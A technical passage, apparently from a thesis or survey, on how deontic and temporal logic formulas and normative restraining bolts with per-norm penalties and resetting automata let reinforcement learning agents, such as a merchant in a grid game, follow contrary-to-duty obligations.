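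The primary obligation must also not conflict with another norm. Suppose a lower-ranking norm required the merchant to take the shortest road, and that road ran through danger. The prohibition would suspend that norm, so deleting the prohibition would bring the norm back into force and oblige the merchant to walk into danger.

Finally, the secondary obligation must not have a secondary obligation of its own. Natasha Alechina, Mehdi Dastani and Brian Logan describe such a chain in their article for *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, a journal issue edited by Villata (2018). A customer must pay an invoice within 7 days, or failing that pay it with 5% interest within 15 days, or failing that with 10% interest within a month. A customer who pays with 10% interest on day 28 has violated the 7-day duty and has not met the 15-day duty that should make up for it, so the trace is not weakly compliant.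 Deleting the 7-day duty makes the same trace weakly compliant, because the only remaining violation is of the 15-day duty, and the customer has met the duty that makes up for that.

The example also shows that the definition of weak compliance is strict about chains. Most creditors would consider the matter settled if a customer paid the full 10%.

### The merchant under a single formula

For the merchant, full compliance reduces to □¬at_danger. The only road to the market runs through a dangerous area, so a merchant that satisfies this formula can never leave the area around its home.

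Weak compliance gives the formula □(at_danger → (¬empty ∧ ○empty)), where "empty" means that the merchant carries neither wood nor ore. The formula describes unloading by its effect, requiring a merchant in danger to have goods now and none at the next step. It does not discourage the merchant from entering danger. The best path that Neufeld and colleagues found under this formula goes through both dangerous areas, although the merchant could have avoided the second. On the same map, a supervisor based on a theorem prover produced the behaviour they wanted.

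Neufeld and colleagues chose the merchant's two paths by hand, each from the paths that satisfied its formula. They had meant to enforce the formulas with a shield, but the tool they planned to use, TEMPEST, was still under development. The two paths therefore illustrate the proofs but add no experimental evidence. They cannot show what a trained agent or a working shield would do if the game pushed the merchant into danger under □¬at_danger.

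### From deontic rules to a formula

Writing one formula for a large set of norms by hand is laborious, especially when some norms have exceptions or override others. Neufeld and colleagues automated this with defeasible deontic logic, in which a rule's conclusion holds unless another rule defeats it. The theorem prover SPINdle derives the obligations that follow from the rules and a list of facts.

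For every possible set of labels, the algorithm treats those labels as the facts and uses the prover to derive which obligations are in force. If the prover derives an obligation but cannot derive that it is met, the algorithm adds the set to a list of bad states. The final formula forbids every state on the list.

Neufeld illustrates this with a room described by two labels, "on" (the lights are on) and "empty". One rule requires saving electricity when the room is empty, and under another, having the lights off counts as saving electricity.

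| Labels that are true | Obligation in force | Is it met? | Bad state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | – | No |
| empty | Save electricity | Yes, the lights are off | No |
| on | None | – | No |
| on, empty | Save electricity | No | Yes |

The only bad state is the one with both labels, so the formula is □¬(on ∧ empty).

In the published algorithm, the formula lists only the labels that are true in a bad state, so it also forbids states where an additional label would excuse the agent. For example, if entering a field is bad without a permit and acceptable with one, the formula forbids being in the field even with a permit. Listing the absent labels as well, as in □¬(field ∧ ¬permit), would fix this.

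Norms about actions need an extra step because the labels describe only states. The designer describes each action by a condition that holds before it and one that holds after it, so "stop" becomes "driving now, not driving at the next step". The algorithm first puts a state with a red light on the bad list, because its labels don't show that the car stops. It then adds each action to the facts in turn. If an action fulfils every obligation in force, the algorithm takes the state off the list and makes the action mandatory there. For the red light, this gives □(red_light → (driving ∧ ○¬driving)).

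This translation is reliable only if each action has effects that nothing else produces. Neufeld gives the example of a duty to sound the horn when an oncoming driver swerves into the lane. If sounding the horn is described as "swerving now, not swerving next", a silent driver counts as complying when the other car corrects itself, and a driver who sounds the horn without effect counts as violating the duty.

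The merchant's formula has a similar flaw if the merchant stays on its square for a step while unloading. At the next step it is still in danger but has no goods, and the formula requires it to have goods at every step in danger. Read literally, the formula would then forbid entering danger at all. Neufeld and colleagues clearly intend it to require one handover per attack, and they choose the merchant's path on that basis.

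The secondary obligation gets lost when the algorithm decides which states are bad. When the merchant is in danger, the prover derives both a duty not to be in danger and a duty to negotiate. Adding "unload" to the facts fulfils only the duty to negotiate. The state therefore stays on the bad list, because the algorithm removes a state only when an action fulfils every obligation. The prover distinguishes unloading from fighting, but the list doesn't record the difference. To get the weak-compliance formula, Neufeld and colleagues deleted the prohibition and ran the algorithm on the remaining norms.

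The number of tests grows exponentially with the number of labels, because n labels form 2ⁿ sets and the algorithm tests each set again with every action. The merchant game has 29 labels, which make about 537 million sets. Neufeld points out that the designer can leave out labels the norms do not use. The merchant's formulas involve only three (at_danger, has_wood and has_ore), so eight sets are enough. The algorithm runs once before training and must run again whenever the norms change.

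### The dispute over temporal logic

The terms of this analysis come from an earlier argument about whether temporal logic can express norms at all. In *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, Governatori (2014) argued that it might not be suitable, and built his case on an invented Privacy Act with three rules:

- An organisation must not collect personal information without a court order.
- Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence against the illegal collection.
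- An organisation must not collect medical information unless it has permission to collect personal information.

Suppose an organisation without a court order collects both personal and medical information, then destroys the personal information unread. The destruction excuses the illegal collection of personal information, but it does not mean the organisation ever had permission to collect it. The ban on collecting medical information therefore applied, and the organisation broke it. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including judges and law professors, and all agreed.

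He then translated the Act into temporal logic. Let A be collecting personal information, B destroying it, C having a court order, and D collecting medical information. He expressed "forbidden" as "never happens" and "permitted" as "eventually happens", because in temporal logic "always" and "eventually" are related in the same way as "obligatory" and "permitted". For compensation he defined a new operator: φ ⊗ ψ is true if φ always holds, or if φ fails at some step and ψ holds at that step or later. The translation has four formulas:

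- ¬C → (¬A ⊗ B): without a court order, do not collect personal information, or else destroy it.
- C → ◇A: a court order permits the collection of personal information.
- □¬A → □¬D: if collecting personal information is forbidden, so is collecting medical information.
- ◇A → ◇D: if collecting personal information is permitted, so is collecting medical information.

The organisation's conduct makes all four formulas true. Destruction follows collection, which satisfies the formula with ⊗. There is no court order, so C → ◇A is true automatically. The organisation collected personal information, so □¬A is false and □¬A → □¬D is true. It also collected medical information, so ◇A → ◇D is true. The translation therefore classifies illegal conduct as compliant.

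Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016) replied in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, and repeated the argument in their 2018 article. They blame the translation, since permission to do something does not mean that it will happen. The formula □¬A → □¬D is meant to ban medical collection, but it stops restricting anything as soon as the organisation collects personal information. Instead of translating the rules one by one, they describe three classes of trace (simplified slightly here):

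- Fully compliant: □(C ∨ (¬A ∧ ¬D))
- Weakly compliant: ◇(¬C ∧ A) ∧ □((¬C ∧ A) → ◇B) ∧ □(¬C → ¬D)
- Violating: ◇(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬◇B)))

Every trace belongs to exactly one class. Here "weakly compliant" excludes fully compliant traces, although the 2022 definition includes them. The organisation collected medical information without a court order, so its trace is violating, as the lawyers said.

The two treatments of compensation also differ for repeat offenders. If an organisation collects data illegally, destroys it, then illegally collects more and keeps it, the organisation satisfies Governatori's operator, because one compensated breach is enough. It violates the formula that Alechina and colleagues use, which requires destruction after every breach. But that formula sets no deadline, and one destruction at the end covers any number of earlier breaches. Alechina and colleagues acknowledge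 that a real law would set a time limit.

Governatori had already conceded that his example defeats only one translation. But he also thought it useless to write formulas to fit the compliant traces, because someone must first do the legal reasoning to find out which traces comply. The 2022 algorithm partly meets this objection by having a prover do that reasoning from the rules, though still outside temporal logic.

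Neufeld and colleagues also proved that Governatori was right to doubt that a temporal formula could stand for the obligation itself. Suppose some formula meant "p is obligatory when q" and was true of exactly the traces that comply. Its negation would mean "p is not obligatory when q". No trace can violate that statement, so every trace complies with it, and the negation must be true of every trace. On any trace that complies with the obligation, the formula and its negation would then both be true, which is impossible. Temporal logic can still describe the traces that comply, which is all Alechina and colleagues needed.

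Their formulas classify behaviour under the Privacy Act correctly, but a learning agent loses information when its designer picks just one. The formula for full compliance does not contain B, so destroying the data has no effect under it. A designer who wants to accept both compliant classes can negate the "violating" formula to get □(¬C → (¬D ∧ (A → ◇B))). Under this formula, the only consequence of collecting personal information illegally is that the data must then be destroyed.

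### Compensation and gentle murder

Accepting both classes is defensible for the Privacy Act. Governatori takes the Act's wording to suggest that the duty to destroy the data is compensatory. Destroying the data unread also removes most of the benefit of collecting it, so an agent trained on the formula would have little reason to collect illegally.

The same approach gives an absurd result for gentle murder. The weak-compliance formula, □(murder → gentle), is true of someone who murders gently every day. The full-compliance formula, □¬murder, forbids this but gives a murderer no reason to be gentle. Neither formula captures a secondary obligation of the sub-ideal kind.

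The merchant's norms, on their sub-ideal reading, are the same kind of case as gentle murder. Handing over the goods also removes less of the violation's benefit than destroying data does, because the merchant keeps the points it earned for gathering the goods.

### How far the result reaches

The two proofs use only the definitions of full and weak compliance, with no temporal operators, so a more expressive logic would not help if the agent still learned only whether a trace met one of these standards. Neufeld and colleagues mention LDLf, a richer logic for finite traces that can express weak compliance naturally, but a weak-compliance formula in LDLf would also make the primary obligation redundant.

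A single formula could still produce the desired behaviour on this map if the merchant had a label "forced", true in any dangerous area that every route to the market passes through. Under the formula □(at_danger → forced) ∧ □((at_danger ∧ attack) → unload), the merchant would enter the first area, unload, and avoid the second. But this adds an exception to the prohibition, so entering the first area no longer counts as a violation. The label also requires working out in advance which areas are unavoidable. If the merchant did enter the avoidable area, the formula would be permanently false, and the merchant would again have no guidance.

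Using several formulas avoids the problem more directly. The table evaluates the merchant's two norms separately and then joined by "and". The last column adds an invented reward of 100 points for never being in danger and 50 for unloading during every attack.

| History | Never in danger | Unloads in every attack in danger | Joined by "and" | Separate rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays out | True | True | True | 150 |
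| Enters and unloads | False | True | False | 50 |
| Enters and fights | False | False | False | 0 |

The separate verdicts distinguish all three ranks of outcome, while the joint verdict merges the bottom two. A single graded reward of 150, 50 or 0 would work just as well, since the proofs apply only to two-valued verdicts.

At the end of the 2022 paper, Neufeld and colleagues similarly proposed an agent with more than one objective, which would aim for full compliance where possible and weak compliance where full compliance was unlikely. In 2025, Neufeld and colleagues made each norm a separate objective. Some earlier planning methods also rank formulas by preference. According to Neufeld and colleagues in 2024, one of these methods includes a relation much like Governatori's compensation operator, but the method needs a model of the environment.

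The 2022 result still applies to recent systems that use one formula. In their 2026 paper on Pac-Man, Neufeld and colleagues conclude from it that a 2024 deep-learning method by Xiao, Li and Wang could not handle contrary-to-duty obligations. This follows if the formula expresses full or weak compliance and the agent learns only from whether the formula is true, but not if the designer added separate rewards for what happens after a violation.

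Using separate formulas solves only part of the problem if each formula still gives one verdict on the entire trace. After entering the first dangerous area, the merchant still has a reason to unload, but none to avoid the second area. To give the merchant a reason to avoid the second area, the prohibition needs its own penalty and an automaton that can detect a second violation.

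## Separate penalties and automata that reset

In 2024, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan built both features into the normative restraining bolt (NRB). The original restraining bolt rewards the agent while a formula for good behaviour is true, whereas an NRB penalises the agent when a formula for bad behaviour becomes true. Each norm has its own formula, automaton and penalty, and the automaton leaves the violated state immediately so that it can detect the next violation.

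### Obligations and sanctions

This approach draws on a 1950s proposal by the logician Alan Ross Anderson to define obligation in terms of necessity. *Relative necessity* (Smiley, 1964) summarises the proposal as saying that an action is forbidden if doing it entails a sanction, and obligatory if omitting it does. Op ("p is obligatory") then means "necessarily, if not p, then s", where s stands for "the sanction applies". Anderson added the axiom that s is not necessary, so it must be possible to avoid the sanction.

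The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* questions the idea that an act is obligatory because omitting it makes someone liable to punishment. The designer of a learning agent can leave that question open, because the agent responds only to numbers and a sanction is easy to turn into a number.

However, Anderson's definition with a single s would not help the merchant, because it yields the same theorems about obligation as standard deontic logic and so inherits Chisholm's puzzle. It also fails when a violation is unavoidable. If the only road runs through danger, s is true whatever the merchant does, so "if not p, then s" is true for every p, and fighting and unloading are both obligatory. Anderson's axiom excludes such cases by assumption.

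An NRB has a separate sanction for each norm. The merchant on the dangerous road can't avoid the sanction for entering, but it can still avoid the one for fighting.

### Violation specifications

A violation specification is a formula that describes bad behaviour, and a designer can get it by negating the compliance specification. For a punctual obligation O(α|β), the compliance specification is □(β → α), and its negation is equivalent to ◇(β ∧ ¬α).

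The compliance specifications for the other two types use one more temporal operator, "release". The formula p R q means that q stays true up to and including the step at which p first becomes true, or until the end of the trace if p never does. With d for the deadline, the three types are:

| Type of obligation | Compliance specification | Violation specification |
|---|---|---|
| Punctual | □(β → α) | ◇(β ∧ ¬α) |
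| Maintenance | □(β → (d R α)) | ◇(β ∧ (¬d U ¬α)) |
| Achievement | □(β → (α R ¬d)) | ◇(β ∧ (¬α U d)) |

Under these formulas, a maintenance obligation requires α to still hold at the step when d arrives, so the driver who has broken down needs the hazard lights on as the recovery truck pulls up. An achievement obligation requires α to come before d, so a merchant that reaches the market at the first step labelled "sundown" is too late. A designer who wants to allow arrival at sunset has to put the label one step later.

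Both of the merchant's norms are punctual. The prohibition F(at_danger) has the violation specification ◇at_danger, and the duty to hand over its goods has ◇(at_danger ∧ attack ∧ ¬unload).

The second formula contains an action, "unload", which is why Neufeld and colleagues added actions to the labels. Without the action, a designer has to describe unloading by its results, as the 2022 formula did, and that description is unreliable. If the merchant arrives with nothing to hand over, its inventory is empty afterwards whether it fought or gave in. A ban on cutting wood raises the same problem, since the merchant is allowed to stand next to a tree as long as it doesn't perform the action "extract".

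### The reward formula

An NRB changes the reward in the extended MDP to

R′(q₁, …, qₙ, s, a) = R(s, a) − Σ rᵢ

where the sum runs over the automata that enter an accepting state when they read the labels of s and the action a. Apart from the minus sign, this is the reward formula of the original bolt. But the automata now accept violations, so the sum is zero as long as the agent breaks no norm, and the agent is then simply pursuing its task.

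### Why bonuses for compliance make the merchant stall

The minus sign matters because penalizing violations and rewarding compliance can lead to different behavior when a norm is conditional. The formula □(β → α) is true for as long as β has not occurred, so a merchant that never goes near a tree satisfies the ban on cutting wood at every step. If the bolt rewards compliance, the merchant receives a reward each time and can collect more by prolonging the episode. Neufeld and colleagues saw agents get stuck in cycles for this reason in their experiments.

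They work through an example on a small map with one dangerous area, one rock and one tree. Extracting a resource earns 50 points, and selling one at the market earns 100. The norm is the ban on extracting wood, and the bolt pays r points for each step that complies. The merchant starts in the dangerous area, and three policies matter:

- Obey: fight, take the ore, leave the wood and sell the ore. This is worth 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹).
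- Disobey: fight, take both and sell both. This is worth 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) − rγ⁴.
- Stall: stay in the dangerous area and keep trying to escape, which never works. After 15 attempts the merchant has taken the maximum damage and loses 50 points. This is worth r(1 + γ + … + γ¹⁴) − 50γ¹⁵.

Obeying is better than disobeying if the bonus r is greater than 50 + 100γ⁶, which is 103.14 when the discount factor γ is 0.9. But stalling collects the bonus for five more steps than obeying does, and obeying is better than stalling only if r is below 59.99. No bonus meets both conditions. The table gives the value of each policy for some choices of r, and for a penalty of 110 points instead.

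| Scheme | Obey | Disobey | Stall | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 50 | 401 | 436 | 387 | Disobey |
| Bonus of 80 | 596 | 612 | 625 | Stall |
| Bonus of 110 | 792 | 787 | 863 | Stall |
| Penalty of 110 | 75 | 71 | −10 | Obey |

The penalty must again exceed 103.14, because the choice between obeying and disobeying is unchanged. But it has no upper limit here, because the agent no longer gains anything by stalling.

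Changing the discount factor can also leave a range of bonuses that satisfy both limits. With γ = 0.8, any bonus between about 76 and 123 would work, but the merchant would then value a sale ten steps away at 11% of its price, down from 35%. Neufeld and colleagues point out that a designer may already have tuned the discount factor for the agent's main task.

The example's value for disobeying assumes that the merchant loses the bonus only at the step when it extracts the wood. An ordinary automaton for □(at_tree → ¬extract) would enter its rejecting sink at that step and give no bonus from then on. The merchant would lose six bonuses, the lower limit on the bonus would fall to about 22, and any bonus between 22 and 60 would make it obey. So the original bolt, taken literally, can handle this map.

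That fix works only by ending the norm's influence at the first violation. A designer who wants the norm to keep guiding the merchant has to let the bonus resume, which brings back the limits of 103.14 and 59.99. The upper limit also applies to the bonuses for all norms combined, because a stalling merchant collects the bonus for every norm it isn't violating. Three such norms with bonuses of 22 each would give it 66 points per step, enough to make stalling the best policy.

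In their 2026 paper on Pac-Man, Neufeld and colleagues call this tendency "procrastination" and say the deep-learning method by Xiao, Li and Wang has it too, because that method rewards compliance. Penalties remove the reward for waiting, but they don't prevent every kind of stalling. If the merchant can avoid a penalty only by never setting off, it has a reason to stay near home, and it did so when the prohibition on danger was the only norm.

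### Returning the automaton after a violation

Every violation specification begins with ◇, so its automaton never leaves the accepting state after reaching it. Under the reward formula, a merchant that had been in danger once would receive the penalty at every later step, whatever it did.

The following trace shows the effect with a penalty of 5 points. The merchant passes through two dangerous areas and unloads in both. The totals ignore discounting.

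| Step | Labels and action | Without a reset | With a reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | at_home, east | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | at_danger, attack, unload | −5 | −5 |
| 2 | east | −5 | 0 |
| 3 | at_danger, attack, unload | −5 | −5 |
| 4 | at_market | −5 | 0 |
| Total | | −20 | −10 |

Suppose the merchant takes a safe square at step 3. Without a reset, its total is still −20, so entering the second dangerous area adds no penalty. If the safe route is one step longer, avoiding the area lowers the total by another 5 points. With a reset, avoiding it improves the total from −10 to −5, and the merchant has the same reason to avoid the second area as it had to avoid the first.

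For punctual and achievement obligations, the automaton resets to its starting state as soon as it reaches the accepting state, without reading another set of labels. Under a punctual obligation, the agent therefore receives a penalty for every step in violation, so a merchant that spends two steps on a dangerous square receives two.

The rule works less well for achievement obligations, because it drops them once the deadline is missed. The merchant that fails to reach the market before sunset receives one penalty, and the automaton goes back to waiting for the trigger. After that, this norm gives the merchant no reason to get there, even late. A duty to pay compensation by a certain date would likewise disappear from the automaton when the date passed, although the victim would still not have been compensated.

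Maintenance obligations need a different rule because an agent can break one repeatedly while it remains in force. For example, the driver must keep the hazard lights on from the breakdown until the truck arrives. The automaton for this obligation has a waiting state, an active state that it enters at the breakdown, and a violated state. If the driver switches the lights off for two steps and the automaton returns to the waiting state after the first, it no longer records that the breakdown happened, and the driver receives no penalty for the second step. Neufeld and colleagues therefore return a maintenance automaton to the state it was in just before the violation. Here that is the active state, so the driver receives a penalty for each step and still has a reason to switch the lights on again.

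This rule leaves a small gap when the lights are already off at the step when the car breaks down. The automaton then moves directly from waiting to violated, so it resets to waiting. The driver is penalized for one step without lights, and the duty then lapses. A designer can close the gap by using a trigger label that stays true for as long as the car is stranded, so that the duty applies again from the next step.

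With the reset, the agent's total penalty becomes a count of violations, weighted by the penalty and discounted over time. This total no longer corresponds to the truth of any formula in the bolt, so Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi's theorem about rewards for making formulas true doesn't directly cover it. In 2025, Neufeld and colleagues wrote the reset into the transition rule of the extended MDP and analysed that MDP without relying on the theorem.

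### The pacifist merchant

The 2024 test of contrary-to-duty obligations used the merchant's two pacifist norms on the map with two dangerous areas. Neufeld and colleagues set the penalty at 5 points for being in danger and 120 for not unloading during an attack. They trained the agent for 5,000 episodes, and the game forced it to keep moving toward the market. The trained merchant entered the first dangerous area, which it could not avoid, and handed over its goods. When it could later choose between a safe path and one with more resources through the second area, it took the safe path.

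The two penalties rank the three outcomes as a secondary obligation requires. An agent that stays out of danger loses no points. In a single step, an agent that is in danger and under attack loses 5 points if it unloads and 125 if it fights. The gap between unloading and fighting has to be large because fighting earns so many points.

It is less obvious how much the 5-point penalty contributes. A merchant that enters the second area is attacked again and must either give up whatever it has gathered since the first attack or lose another 120 points. The secondary obligation therefore discourages it from entering even without the prohibition. That doesn't seem to be quite enough on this map, since in a later calculation for the same norms, the smallest sufficient penalty for being in danger was 2.9 points. On a map with more to gain beyond the second area, 5 points might be too little.

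Neufeld and colleagues state that without the reset the merchant would have gone through the second area, because it would be punished either way. This follows from the reward formula if the penalty from the 5-point norm determines the merchant's route, but they don't report a training run without the reset. Their evidence is the path of one trained agent on one deterministic map, and they chose the penalties by trial and error. In *Built to Behave* (2026), a thesis on restraining bolts, Tulcan gives this trial and error as the reason for a later version that computes the penalties.

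The pacifist test also makes little use of the automata. An automaton for a punctual obligation has only a starting state and a violated state, and with the reset it never stays in the violated one, so it carries no information from one step to the next. An ordinary reward function would produce the same agent if it deducted 5 points for every step in danger and 120 for every step under attack there without unloading. The test is therefore good evidence that separate penalties can make an agent follow a secondary obligation, at least one that must be met immediately, but it is almost no evidence about duties that depend on what happened earlier.

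A norm set called "early" does require memory. Its only norm is an achievement obligation to reach the market before sunset after being at home, with a penalty of 50 points. The trained merchant takes a shorter, less profitable route and arrives in time.

NRBs can handle exceptions by offsetting a penalty with a reward. In another norm set, the merchant must not extract wood, but it may do so if it has none. Neufeld and colleagues attach a penalty of 100 points to ◇(at_tree ∧ extract) and a reward of 100 points to ◇(at_tree ∧ extract ∧ ¬has_wood). When the merchant extracts its first piece of wood, both formulas become true and the amounts cancel out. If it extracts wood when it already has some, only the penalty applies. The trained merchant extracts wood exactly once.

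This preserves the difference between an exception and a contrary-to-duty obligation. An exception, such as the permission to have a fence by the sea, cancels the penalty. Meeting a contrary-to-duty obligation avoids a further penalty but leaves the original one in place, so the merchant that unloads has still lost 5 points for being in danger.

### Suspending a norm at a cost

Neufeld and colleagues compare their reset for maintenance obligations to an earlier technique that Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) developed in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* for agents whose norms conflict. The technique starts from the case where an agent cannot satisfy all its norms together, so every policy ties at zero probability of full compliance.

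Kasenberg and Scheutz give each norm a temporal-logic formula and a weight. At every step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and decides whether to keep or suspend each norm. When it suspends a norm, it receives a penalty equal to the norm's weight, and the norm's automaton stays in its current state for that step. The norm applies again at the next step, as if the suspended step had not happened. The agent looks for a policy that satisfies the norms with the lowest total penalty, where the penalty for a suspension t steps from now is γᵗ times the norm's weight.

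They tested this on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot that shares two rooms with a human. The robot's norms, with their weights, are to keep the rooms clean (1), not to interrupt people who are talking (5), not to get damaged (200) and not to let humans get injured (40,000). The discount factor is 0.99. In three of the scenarios the norms pull in different directions:

- A puddle would damage the robot if it tried to vacuum it, but the water evaporates in three steps. Waiting costs 1 + 0.99 + 0.99², or about 2.97, and vacuuming costs 200. The robot waits, and cleans up other messes in the meantime.
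- Broken glass would damage the robot and injure the human, who changes rooms with a probability of 0.125 per step. Leaving the glass for one step costs at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001. The robot vacuums it up and accepts the damage.
- With the same glass, the robot can warn the human, who may be on the phone. Interrupting costs 3.96 on average and never cleaning up the glass costs 100, for a total of 103.96. This is less than 200, so the robot gives the warning and leaves the glass on the floor forever.

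The last result depends heavily on discounting. Permanently suspending the cleaning norm incurs a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99. If γ were 0.999, the penalty would be 1,000, and vacuuming would be penalized less. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that it is debatable whether future wrongs should count for less. NRBs discount future violations in the same way, so the question applies to them too.

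In both methods, a violation is penalized and the norm's automaton keeps working afterward. But Kasenberg and Scheutz designed theirs for planning, so the robot must know in advance how likely each action is to lead to each state, whereas an agent with an NRB can learn by trial and error. Their method also needs much more computation as norms are added, because every ordinary action comes in one version for each combination of kept and suspended norms, or 16 versions with four norms. An NRB adds automaton states but no actions, because the automata detect violations by themselves.

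Kasenberg and Scheutz also left out permissions and contrary-to-duty obligations. After failing to remove the glass, the robot warns the human only because this prevents an injury, which would carry a large penalty. The warning may look like a contrary-to-duty act because it limits the harm from that failure, but none of the robot's norms requires it. An apology after an injury would prevent nothing, so the robot would never apologize unless its designer added a norm that required it. The method seems to allow such a norm, with its own automaton and weight, but Kasenberg and Scheutz did not try one.

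## Encoding a repair that stays owed

The merchant hands over its goods during the attack, but most reparational obligations fall due later. A customer may have a month to pay late interest. During that month, the customer's surroundings can be identical to those of someone who owes nothing, so the automaton has to record the debt in its state.

### An automaton for one debt

Suppose the merchant's map has a toll bridge. (The bridge and its automaton are a worked construction, not part of the published game.) The primary obligation is O(a|b): when the merchant is on the bridge (b), it must pay the toll (a). If it crosses without paying, it must pay a fine (c) before dusk (d), a label that is true for one step each evening. The violation specification for the duty to pay the fine is

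◇(b ∧ ¬a ∧ (¬c U d))

Neufeld and colleagues use this formula for a broken achievement obligation, with the violation b ∧ ¬a as the trigger. The primary obligation keeps its own formula, ◇(b ∧ ¬a), and its own penalty.

The automaton for the fine has three states. In "idle" the merchant owes nothing, in "owed" it has crossed without paying and still owes the fine, and in "defaulted" dusk has come before it paid the fine.

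| State | Labels at this step | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| idle | No violation (b is false or a is true) | idle |
| idle | Violation, c, no d | idle |
| idle | Violation, no c, no d | owed |
| idle | Violation, d | defaulted |
| owed | No c, no d | owed |
| owed | c, no d | idle |
| owed | d, with or without c | defaulted |

"Defaulted" is the accepting state, so the merchant receives the penalty when the automaton enters it. In an NRB, the automaton then immediately returns to "idle". The next table follows three merchants who cross without paying at step 0. Each cell gives the labels at that step and the state that follows.

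| Step | Pays in time | Never pays | Pays at dusk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | b → owed | b → owed | b → owed |
| 1 | none → owed | none → owed | none → owed |
| 2 | c → idle | none → owed | none → owed |
| 3 | d → idle | d → defaulted | c, d → defaulted |

The third merchant pays but still defaults, because the formula requires c to come before d. A designer who wants to accept payment at dusk can write ¬c U (d ∧ ¬c) instead, which needs no extra states.

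The transitions from "idle" have two other odd results. A merchant that crosses at dusk defaults before it can pay, and one that pays the fine while still on the bridge never owes anything. Adding the "next" operator, as in b ∧ ¬a ∧ ○(¬c U d), fixes both problems by starting the debt one step later, and the automaton still has three states.

The state "owed" is what lets the merchant learn when to pay. Suppose the fine costs 10 points, the penalty for defaulting is 50, and the discount factor is 0.9. The merchant is passing the toll office three steps before dusk, its last chance to pay. In "owed", paying is worth −10 and walking past is worth −50 × 0.9³, or about −36, so it pays. In "idle", paying is still worth −10 but walking past is worth 0, so it keeps its money. The square on the map is the same in both cases. (Discounting shrinks a late penalty, so the designer has to allow for the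 delay when choosing its size.)

The reset to "idle" cancels the debt after a default, as it does for any achievement obligation. If the automaton returned to "owed" instead, the merchant would receive another penalty at every dusk until it paid. This change adds no states either.

The closest test with a learning agent is the "early" norm set. Its automaton has the same structure, but the duty is triggered by being at home instead of by a violation, and met by reaching the market before sunset instead of by a repair. The test shows that an agent can learn to meet a duty that stays open for many steps. But that duty applied from the start of the journey, so the merchant did not have to learn to act differently on the same square depending on whether it owed something.

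### Two ways to avoid paying

If the merchant crosses the bridge twice without paying, the automaton is still in "owed" after the second crossing, and a single fine returns it to "idle". The translation is correct, because the formula only requires a fine between each violation and the next dusk, and one fine can meet that requirement for both crossings. The formula that Alechina and colleagues wrote for the Privacy Act has the same property. A merchant that already owes a fine can therefore cross again without increasing its debt, and only the penalty for the primary obligation discourages the second crossing.

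The designer can fix this with a counter, which replaces the "owed" state with states for one fine, two fines and so on up to a maximum K. Each unpaid crossing adds one and each fine paid subtracts one. At dusk, the merchant should receive a penalty for every fine it still owes. An NRB has one fixed penalty per automaton, so this requires either several automata or a reward machine, in which the reward can depend on the machine's state.

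The counter needs a maximum because a finite automaton cannot count without limit. If the merchant already owes the maximum of K fines, the next crossing would again add nothing to its debt. The designer can prevent this by charging the default penalty immediately for any crossing beyond the maximum.

A deadline that runs from each violation, such as "within k steps", needs more memory than a shared deadline like dusk. If one payment clears everything, the automaton only has to track the oldest debt. If each violation needs its own payment, the automaton has to record which of the last k steps contained a violation the merchant has not yet paid for. The table counts the states the agent can be in when it chooses an action, so it omits "defaulted", which the automaton exits at once.

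| What the automaton tracks | States |
|---|---|
| One debt, due at dusk | 2 |
| Up to K debts, due at dusk | K + 1 |
| One debt, due within k steps | k + 1 |
| A separate debt for each violation, each due within k steps | 2ᵏ |

With a limit of ten steps, the last row gives 1,024 states. The agent has to learn a separate copy of the map for each state, and the number of copies multiplies across norms. Three duties require 8 copies if each has a single debt, and 64 if each has a counter up to three.

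The merchant can also avoid the fine by finishing early. If it reaches the market before dusk and the episode ends there, the deadline never arrives and the formula stays false. This gives the merchant a reason to hurry to the market or to end the episode in some other way.

The fix is to treat the end of the episode as a deadline. LTLf can identify the last step with ¬○true, which holds only when there is no next step. But an automaton that reads one step at a time cannot detect that a step is the last, so the translation makes "owed" an accepting state, and any trace that ends there counts as a violation. This works for judging a finished trace, but an NRB would penalise the merchant as soon as it entered "owed", before it had a chance to pay.

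A learning agent therefore needs a label, "end", that is true at the final step, and the formula becomes ◇(b ∧ ¬a ∧ (¬c U (d ∨ end))). If the episode ends at the market, the merchant's position already determines this label, so the fix adds no states. If the episode ends after T steps, the agent's state also has to include the time, because otherwise the penalty would seem to arrive at random. Including the time can multiply the number of states by up to T.

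A time limit chosen for training can also end the episode before the norm's deadline at dusk. It would then penalise a merchant that was on its way to the toll office with hours to spare, and the merchant would learn to pay earlier than the norm requires. Letting the episode run until dusk avoids this but makes training longer.

### Chains of remedies

A missed repair often leads to a further duty. *Logic of Violations* (Governatori and Rotolo, 2006) introduced the compensation operator ⊗ to represent such duties. The formula a ⊗ c means that a is obligatory and that c is the reparation if a fails. In a ⊗ c₁ ⊗ c₂, c₂ becomes obligatory if a and c₁ both fail. Governatori used a temporal version of the operator in his Privacy Act example in 2014.

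In classical logic, "a, or if not a then c" is equivalent to "a or c", which treats the duty a and its remedy c as equally good. The operator ⊗ makes order matter, so a ⊗ c ranks the duty above the remedy.

Governatori and Rotolo build these chains from separate rules. If one rule makes a obligatory and another makes c obligatory when a fails, an inference rule combines them into a ⊗ c. They then delete any rule whose content the chain already covers. If a fails and c holds, the agent has violated a duty with no remedy attached under the separate rules, but has used the remedy under the chain.

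They define three verdicts. A situation is "ideal" if the agent meets the primary obligation or the obligation does not apply, "sub-ideal" if the agent violates it but fulfils one of the remedies, and "non-ideal" if the agent violates it and fulfils none of them. For a duty with one remedy, these verdicts are the three ranks of outcome that a secondary obligation needs.

The verdicts handle long chains better than the 2022 definition of weak compliance does. In the invoice example, the customer who pays with 10% interest on day 28 counts as sub-ideal but not as weakly compliant. However, a customer who pays with 5% interest on day 12 gets the same verdict, so the verdict alone gives no reason to pay sooner. Governatori and Rotolo suggest adding degrees of violation but leave this to future work.

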